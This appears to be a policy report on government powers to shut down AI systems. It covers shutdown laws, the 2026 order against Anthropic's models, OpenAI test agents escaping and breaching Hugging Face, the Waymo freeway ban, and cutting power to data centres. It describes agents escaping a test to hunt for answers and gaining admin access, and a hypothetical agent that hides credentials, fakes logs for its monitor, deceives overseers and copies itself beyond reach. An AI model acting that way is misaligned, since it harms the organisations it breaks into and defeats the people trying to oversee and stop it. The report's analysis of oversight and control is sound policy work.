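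Ministers can make regulations under the Act only if they are satisfied that existing law would be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can issue new ones. They cannot create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. A minister could use them to order a data centre in Slough to stop running a model, but unless officials had an order ready, somebody would have to draft it during the emergency.

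China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). That listing does not give anyone the power to order a shutdown. Guidelines that a national standards committee issued in September 2025 are more specific but not binding. They set out ten categories of generative AI incident, four levels of severity, and steps for companies to take before, during and after an emergency.

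Chinese officials would more likely use ordinary regulation to issue a binding order. The 2023 generative AI rules let regulators suspend a service whose provider seriously breaks them, and the Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council approve temporary restrictions on communications in a particular area during a major public-security incident. Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules deal mainly with content and security, and that its preparations for an AI catastrophe are underdeveloped.

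In February 2026, The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* described China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Australia intended to rely on its existing crisis framework, where the nearest category is a cyber incident, meaning one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of these, so officials might lose the first hours working out which minister was in charge. The Strategist recommends deciding in advance who can authorise each response, such as pausing a service or returning to an earlier version, and how it would affect essential functions that depend on the AI.

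### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), which is before the House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The sponsors' draft, dated 13 July, would give the power to order a shutdown to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency.

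The draft covers only large commercial systems. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. At $3 an hour for an H100 chip, that would buy about 5 × 10^25 operations, which is between the EU and California thresholds. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The law would not cover a laboratory with a dangerous model but no customers, or a new company in its first year of sales. The Secretary could change these definitions by rule, first within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

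An order requires a "covered incident", and there are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
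- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting at its own weights without permission.

In *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, Rozen (2026) described the power as applying to models that endanger human life or the economy. The draft is broader, because only its second kind of incident requires any harm. A coding agent that ignored a customer's instructions and rewrote the rules it was working under might count as a loss-of-control scenario, even if the customer noticed within a minute and lost nothing. The main protection against overreaction is that the ordered action must be proportionate to the incident.

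The power doesn't cover a threat that is still building, because the Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, must determine that an incident "has occurred". The Secretary could not issue an order merely because tests showed that a popular model could design a new pathogen, or because intelligence officers learned that a foreign government was about to steal the model's weights. The draft does ask the Secretary to consider requiring companies to prepare milder steps for use when there is evidence of a credible risk, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version. But that passage concerns what companies must be able to do, and an order would still require an incident. A British minister, by contrast, could act on an emergency that was about to occur.

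The breach that prompted the bill might not have qualified either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing and that a covered system must be one the company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out, since the draft defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in a controlled environment. The requirement that the company offer the system to others would be harder to get around.

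Companies would have to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. They would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, which is slow compared with California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Until the report arrived, the Secretary would have to rely on the press, the victims or a subpoena to learn of the incident. Oddly, the rule requiring companies to have a shutdown capability is due 90 days after enactment, but the department's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down are not due until day 180.

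After an order, the company must preserve the weights and activity records, warn its users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance by inspection or audit. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The draft sets no expiry date for an order and no standard of proof for the finding behind it. It requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline.

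A shutdown order depends on the developer to build the switch and operate it, so it won't help if the company has lost control of its systems. The fines could also be too small to deter the largest companies. An ordinary violation would cost up to $2 million a day and a breach of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. A company that earned more than that from the system would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay in fines. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and defying a court order is riskier than paying a fine.

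In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress begins in January. If that fails, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, so he would then have more influence over their agenda.

### Other proposals in Congress and California

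Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone who sells an advanced model in the United States to build in a shutdown switch. The company would decide whether to use the switch, and the government could not use it. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the mandate was so open-ended that it might force doctors to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

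The objection blocked the shortcut but did not defeat the bill, which is still unlikely to pass. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect it or two other AI bills to advance. Even if the bill passed, it would be a weak societal failsafe, because it would help when a company wanted to stop its model and couldn't, but not when the company failed to see the danger or hoped to avoid the cost of stopping.

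California may act before Congress does. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order calling for an expert panel to develop new safety measures (Chen, *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, 2026). One of the recommendations that followed on 18 November would give the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Officials could use this authority on systems they deem dangerous, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

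That trigger is looser than a list of incidents that have already occurred. The wider plan also goes further than the House bill. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) describes baseline standards for all AI developers, with independent testing both during training and after release. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Most of that work would happen inside laboratories, on models that the House bill would not cover because they have no customers.

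Neither the executive order nor the recommendations create a shutdown power. The legislature would have to pass a law that sets out which official gives the order, what evidence is required and how a company can appeal. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, a state order could in practice shut down a model nationwide. The companies would probably challenge it as an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce.

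Congress could also restrict the state's plans. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those categories do not obviously include a shutdown order, but without reports and audits, California would have less evidence to base one on. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline on 19 November that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text had followed as of late November.

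### Emergency powers before an emergency

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has happened. These powers let officials skip hearings and legislative votes because a crisis leaves no time for them. If a crisis is only forecast, there may be time to legislate, and the case for skipping those steps is weaker.

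A government might also be tempted to use a shutdown order against a company that had annoyed it. The House bill increases this risk by defining loss of control broadly. If most large developers have had a qualifying incident, an administration could choose which of them to punish. The proportionality requirement would help, but the company would have to obey the order first and then persuade a court that it was disproportionate.

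Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the law and national security publication Lawfare, that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. What it would turn off is hard to define because "shut down" might mean one version of a model, every model a company sells, or the products that hospitals and banks have built on those models. Public pressure could make hasty answers more likely. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause.

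The sponsors think having no law is more dangerous. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) includes supporters' argument that no law guarantees companies can shut their systems down. In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, on his website, Lieu calls for "clear authority and process" at the federal level, and Moran describes the switch as compatible with continued progress in AI. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation likens the power to keeping a foot ready at the brake.

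The June letter to Anthropic supports the sponsors' point that officials who lack a suitable power may stretch an unsuitable one, with less court review than the House bill would allow. The requirement that an incident has occurred largely answers Frazier's objection, but it leaves officials without a power to act early. A law could partly address this by letting them issue a short, fixed-term order on strong evidence of an imminent threat. The order would lapse unless a judge extended it, roughly as temporary restraining orders already do. Such a law would still need to define strong evidence, and current tests of AI systems may not provide such evidence.

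### Orders across borders

A US order could stop an American company's model on servers in Ireland as well as Ohio, because the company controls both. It would have much less effect on a foreign developer. The House bill isn't expressly limited to American companies, and it would let the Secretary investigate abroad where other laws permit. But a company with no staff or assets in the United States could ignore the fines. The US government could then try to block the service at home while the model kept running elsewhere.

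Most other governments have the reverse problem, since the models their citizens use come from abroad. If an agent built on an American model attacked Australian hospitals from a rented server in Ireland, Australia could disconnect the hospitals but would need Irish help with the server and American help with the model. The Strategist therefore urges Australia to set up lines of communication on AI incidents, especially with the United States. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which China has not joined, is a partial precedent because it requires each member to keep a contact point open around the clock. Those contacts help with criminal investigations and electronic evidence but have no authority to order a model offline.

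Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel gives neither government power over the other's companies, but it may be most useful for explaining what is happening during an incident. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, four days of uncertainty like those after the Hugging Face breach could be dangerous. A prompt message that the attack was an accident might prevent retaliation, but China would have to believe it and would want evidence that somebody had stopped the agents.

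Someone also has to answer when one government calls another. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from the US defence secretary. For AI incidents, the two governments would need to name officials who will take calls at any hour, and give them a quick way to reach whoever can order a company in their own country to stop.

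## What happened when governments suspended AI systems in 2026?

American officials ordered AI systems out of use at least twice in 2026. In June the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways. A more serious failure occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the companies involved dealt with it themselves, without any known order from a public authority.

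### The June order to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the trouble began when the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

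- 12 June: Officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Fortune (2026) reports, from a source familiar with the company, that the demand came without warning and that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.
- 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time: Anthropic received the department's letter.
- 12 June, about 8:50 pm: Anthropic announced on its status page that it had suspended both models. The time comes from a copy of the notice, IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).
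- 26 June: The department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable stayed restricted.
- 30 June: The department lifted the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic restored access.

The department sent its order as a private notice called an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the text, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to every foreign national except lawful US residents. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

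The legal argument is weakest on the word "release". Access by a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the owner releases the technology itself. People who use Fable send a prompt and get an answer, but they don't see the weights or source code. The department has also classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Its rules don't count potential access as a release, which weakens any argument that foreign laboratories might copy the model by distillation (training a new model on its answers). The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the department lifted it.

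Officials gave their reasons piecemeal, mostly outside the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives another possible reason, which is that somebody in China may have been using Mythos. A ban on foreign users would make more sense in that case, but Semafor could not establish which organisation was involved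 or how it gained access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) partly blames personality clashes between officials and the company.

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it that evening. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. Later it tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the results, because Amazon's finding had led to the loss of its newest product. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

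The suspension affected many more people than foreigners because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records that Amazon's cloud business also withdrew both models in every region at Anthropic's request. The software company Notion removed Fable from its product within hours and moved customers' agents to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Notion's incident stayed open for 18 days and 19 hours, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). Mythos users who had been looking for weaknesses in their own systems lost the model for at least two weeks.

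To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned an agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks" in a letter quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, but it is hard to tell from that phrase which promise mattered.

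In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House beforehand, Kessler answered, "It wasn't based on a phone call." Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which is the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Anthropic reports that researchers from that centre tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it's unclear what the government's evaluators had found on 12 June. Officials also did not explain which military-intelligence use they feared, or why a jailbreak that any American could also use called for a ban on foreigners.

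### The July break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model it never meant to release. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

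- 27 June: A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in a test. The staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- 11 to 13 July: The agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend. Its security team, helped by AI tools, detected and contained the intrusion.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it. It had already told law enforcement.
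- 19 July: OpenAI's monitoring picked up suspicious activity in the company's own systems.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected this with the break-in and stopped the test.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.
- 25 July: OpenAI stopped all training and inference on the research model.

OpenAI (2026) first wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already closed the breach by then. It had also contacted the FBI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which summarises Reuters. OpenAI's later technical report shows that its staff contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about OpenAI's own data. OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruders seven days after the break-in ended.

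During that week, no official would have known which company to order to stop. Hugging Face had protected its own servers, but the agents kept working elsewhere. On 19 July they were exploiting another flaw inside OpenAI, and eventually gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems.

Safeguards also hindered the investigators. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

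Public officials responded after the danger had passed. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen attorneys general from other states wrote to OpenAI, asking it to preserve records and to "cease and desist" from tests of this kind until it could show that it ran them safely. They warned of "substantial and irreparable harm", which is close to what a judge would need to find before granting an injunction, but their letter was a request that OpenAI could legally have refused. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) used a compulsory power by issuing a subpoena for information. Congress had less leverage. In a follow-up letter, Congressman Greg Casar's office complained that OpenAI had still not released the logs he had asked for.

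In July, OpenAI was seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Officials could therefore delay a product, but that power was poorly suited to this incident because the research model was not going to become a product and had caused the damage before any release. OpenAI delayed its Astra model and slowed development while it reviewed its safety practices. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

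### The November order to Waymo

California has regulated driverless cars for years. A company needs a permit from the state DMV before it can operate one commercially on public roads, and the DMV can later restrict or suspend that permit. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025.

- May 2026: Waymo paused freeway rides because its cars had trouble with construction zones. In June it told federal regulators of more than a dozen cases in which cars had entered closed work zones on freeways. It later resumed the service.
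- 5 November: Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.
- 6 November: A Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. A video of it spread widely.
- 11 November: The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.
- 17 November: The DMV made the order public.

The dates come mainly from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV changed both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for carrying passengers and one for testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety", named the two November incidents, and said that earlier corrective measures had not ended the incursions into construction zones. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Highway 101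 and no cars collided (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

Waymo then went further than the order and stopped freeway rides in all five markets that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on city streets continued, and so did freeway testing with a specialist behind the wheel. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it reopens the freeways to them. It has set no timetable for a decision.

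Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure covers all its driverless miles, and the freeway service was only a year old, so it doesn't show whether the cars were safe around a closed freeway lane. But it does mean that a broader ban could have led to more deaths if passengers had gone back to ordinary cars. The DMV avoided that risk by restricting only the roads where it had evidence of a fault.

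### How the three compare

| | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, July | Waymo, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the stop | Commerce Department | Nobody outside the companies | California DMV |
| Evidence behind it | A reported jailbreak that officials did not publish | A break-in, and matching clues from two companies' investigations | Two named incidents, after more than a dozen earlier ones |
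| Speed | About 3.5 hours from letter to shutdown | Seven days from the end of the break-in until OpenAI stopped the test | Six days from the first November incident to the order |
| Precision | Two models, but every user | One test, then a group of related models | One type of road in one state |
| Side effects | Over two weeks without the models for most customers | Delays to OpenAI's research and products | No driverless freeway rides |
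| Reasons given | None in detail | A long technical report, five weeks after disclosure | A stated hazard, public after six days |
| Way back | Private negotiation | OpenAI's own decision | Proof that the cars can handle named hazards |

California had a permit it could amend, so it could remove freeway driving and leave the rest in place. The DMV also already knew who operated the cars. Under new state rules described by Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars for the length of an incident, and any car already inside has to leave. At the other extreme, Cruise lost both its driverless permits, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Commerce Department had no permit for Fable and no conditions it could tighten, so it used a rule about foreigners, which Anthropic could obey only by shutting out everyone.

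The permit system was not especially fast, however. Waymo had already paused its freeway service once that year to fix the fault, which then came back. After the cars drove into the closure on 5 November, the DMV took six days to act. That may be reasonable for a company with a few thousand cars and no injuries, but agents like OpenAI's can do a great deal in six days. Road incidents are also unusually easy for outsiders to judge, since a passing driver can film one, whereas comparable evidence about a language model is usually in the developer's logs.

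### Two readings of June

The June shutdown is good evidence that a government order can take a major AI model offline within hours. Anthropic withdrew its newest models worldwide, from its own service and from Amazon's cloud, and kept its older models running. The withdrawn models came back when the order ended. The shutdown happened on a Friday evening with almost no notice, and most proposed failsafes have never been tested on that scale. The company had strong reasons to hurry, including the department's threat, quoted in the Miami Herald, of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply.

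All this shows that the off switch worked, but not that using it made anyone safer. If Anthropic's tests are right, models that stayed online, including Opus 4.8, could do what had alarmed the government. Customers such as Notion moved their agents to Opus 4.8, so if the danger was real, many users would have faced it there too without knowing. If the government had explained its concern, they could have chosen a safer substitute, or at least decided whether they needed one. Officials may have had good reason to keep a working jailbreak out of a public letter, but they could have shown the evidence to Anthropic, or to a judge in private.

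The events of June can also be read as a warning about unexplained power, though the evidence for this is mostly about what happened afterwards. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export-control law. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a person familiar with events describes the result as "a de-facto licensing regime", in which companies will avoid antagonizing the White House. Kessler's testimony to Congress supports that description. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government new models before release, and Kessler said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

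Officials would defend this as effective deterrence, and a government source told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. But a power with no published standard could make the next emergency harder to handle. Companies that have seen the government take a competitor's product off the market over a single report of a narrow jailbreak might share fewer of their own findings, and outside monitoring depends heavily on what companies share. Officials who act on evidence that later looks thin could also get less cooperation when the evidence is strong. Neither effect is visible yet, and the bills that followed in Congress would at least bring some of these decisions before a court.

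On balance, the June suspension is better evidence about the machinery for suspending AI systems than about the people who decide when to use it. It also tested that machinery under easy conditions. Anthropic ran the models as an online service, knew which cloud companies offered them and obeyed an order it thought was wrong, and the models did not resist. The shutdown in the July incident was harder, even though OpenAI was willing. Its staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but they later found one more version still in light use and stopped it on 29 July.

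## Can cutting power or networks stop an AI system?

Anthropic and OpenAI used their own controls to stop their models in 2026. If a developer refused to act, or no longer controlled the computers, officials could try to cut off the electricity or the network connections. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that no federal or state official in the United States could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly. They consider disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best. They think the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts if the companies involved won't act voluntarily.

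### Six steps to the plug

Colgan and colleagues place grid disconnection at the end of a ladder of responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | The developer, or the company using the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and revoke its passwords | The developer and the cloud provider | The system has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
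| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the site | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control of its own systems, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force others to disconnect the site from networks | Companies that carry or exchange internet traffic, and the building's operator | One missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
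| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, the grid operator and the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

OpenAI had trouble with each of the first three steps during the Hugging Face incident. For example, an early alert didn't stop the test, and staff overlooked a model version. The company has since overhauled its response system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which rely partly on an AI monitor. Automation would save time, but this would not be a societal failsafe because the developer would still own both the monitor and the switch.

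Officials would need the later steps only if the earlier ones had failed. The earlier steps could fail because the developer is unwilling to act, because it is unable to, because the system has turned the developer's own monitoring and passwords against the developer, or because people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable, hostile system would try to cause all four failures, for example by deceiving the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

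A later step on the ladder can be less drastic than an earlier one. In *AI Kill Switches*, published in November 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out that each level has its own owner and its own narrow and broad actions. A network company can block one address or sever many connections, and a data centre's operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Switching off a few servers at step 4 could therefore do much less damage than Anthropic's worldwide withdrawal of Fable in June, which was a step 3 measure.

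The right switch may also belong to a company that has never built an AI model. Before issuing an order, officials would have to work out where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to end it, who can carry it out, and how to check that it worked. Colgan and colleagues find that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

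### When a power cut would be useful

Colgan and colleagues focus their case for a power cut on a moderately dangerous system that is running on identifiable hardware and that its developer can't shut down. They don't base the case on a threat to civilisation, because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in such an emergency.

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates extra passwords for itself under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It collects payments disguised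 as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not help here, because a mid-sized firm's agent probably wouldn't earn enough for the bill to cover it. The data centre's operator would be best placed to act, since it can normally cut power to one customer's cabinets without shutting down other tenants. But it may hesitate to cut off a paying customer whose own records look normal, because it could be liable for breach of contract if the accusation were wrong. A court order would protect the operator, which is one reason the authors expect the courts to matter more than the grid.

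All this assumes that the agent can't quickly set itself up somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues accept that some agents seem able to move to almost any device, and that cutting power or networks is unlikely to work if the agent can move faster than people can find it and issue an order. An agent could copy the 1,000-gigabyte model in the earlier example over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes, which is probably less time than a judge would need to issue an emergency order. It would still need somewhere to run the copy, though, and the machines it has stolen passwords for might not have enough memory. A power cut is most useful against a system that is large, has few places to go, or hasn't detected that anyone is looking for it.

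### Why officials could not do it quickly

Utilities have the equipment to cut off customers. During a severe power shortage, grid operators order them to disconnect whole districts so that the rest of the grid doesn't collapse. Millions of Texan homes lost power this way in February 2021. The obstacle to disconnecting an AI system is mainly legal. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), which summarises the Brown paper, grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for software in one building harming people thousands of miles away. A utility can usually disconnect a customer with dangerous wiring, but that wouldn't cover a data centre whose wiring is safe.

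Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. For example, responders might struggle to find the building, the site might have backup power, or it might be legally and institutionally unclear who may act. An agent that rents computing power through intermediaries could be hard to locate. A single copy also needs so few chips that even a thorough register of large data centres might not list the building where it runs.

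Backup power is the main technical problem with cutting power. Data centres sell reliability, so their owners spend heavily on batteries and diesel generators to keep the computers running if the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to their own supplies almost simultaneously, which took around 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid.

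Generators eventually run out of fuel, and a big site's would run out fairly soon. A litre of diesel yields roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The 10,000-chip training cluster described earlier draws about 13 megawatts before cooling, so it would burn about 90,000 litres a day, or three large tanker loads. Police could stop the tankers at the gate. But two servers running a single copy of a model draw only 20 kilowatts and would use about 140 litres a day, so a 1,000-litre tank would last them a week. Cutting off the grid and the fuel could therefore end a training run within days, but would be a slow way to stop one running copy.

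Backup systems sometimes fail, which might help a power cut stop an AI system, but nobody could count on it. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that rapid swings in power demand are causing batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out.

Some data centres hardly depend on the grid, so a utility couldn't shut them down by cutting off their supply. Owens and Bazilian (2026), in *As data centers go off-grid, utilities face new cost and planning risks*, expect a meaningful share of new capacity to supply some or all of its own power by the end of the decade. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already has a data centre with its own gas plant. DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, reports that when a lawsuit challenged the plant's turbines, the Justice Department intervened on xAI's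 side and the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security. A government that relies on a data centre for military work would also have a strong reason not to shut it down.

A more promising switch is the emergency power-off button found in many computer rooms. It is meant for fires and disconnects the equipment from both the grid and the backup supply. An official with a warrant and a cooperative technician could use it without involving the utility. They would still need to know which room to enter, and the button would switch off every customer's equipment in that room.

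### What the Energy Department can order

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, is the closest thing to a federal emergency power over electricity supply. In an emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order any temporary connections, generation, delivery or transmission of electricity that the Secretary judges will best meet the need. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes this discretion as broad enough to cover almost any temporary change to how the electricity system runs. An emergency can arise from a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or "other causes".

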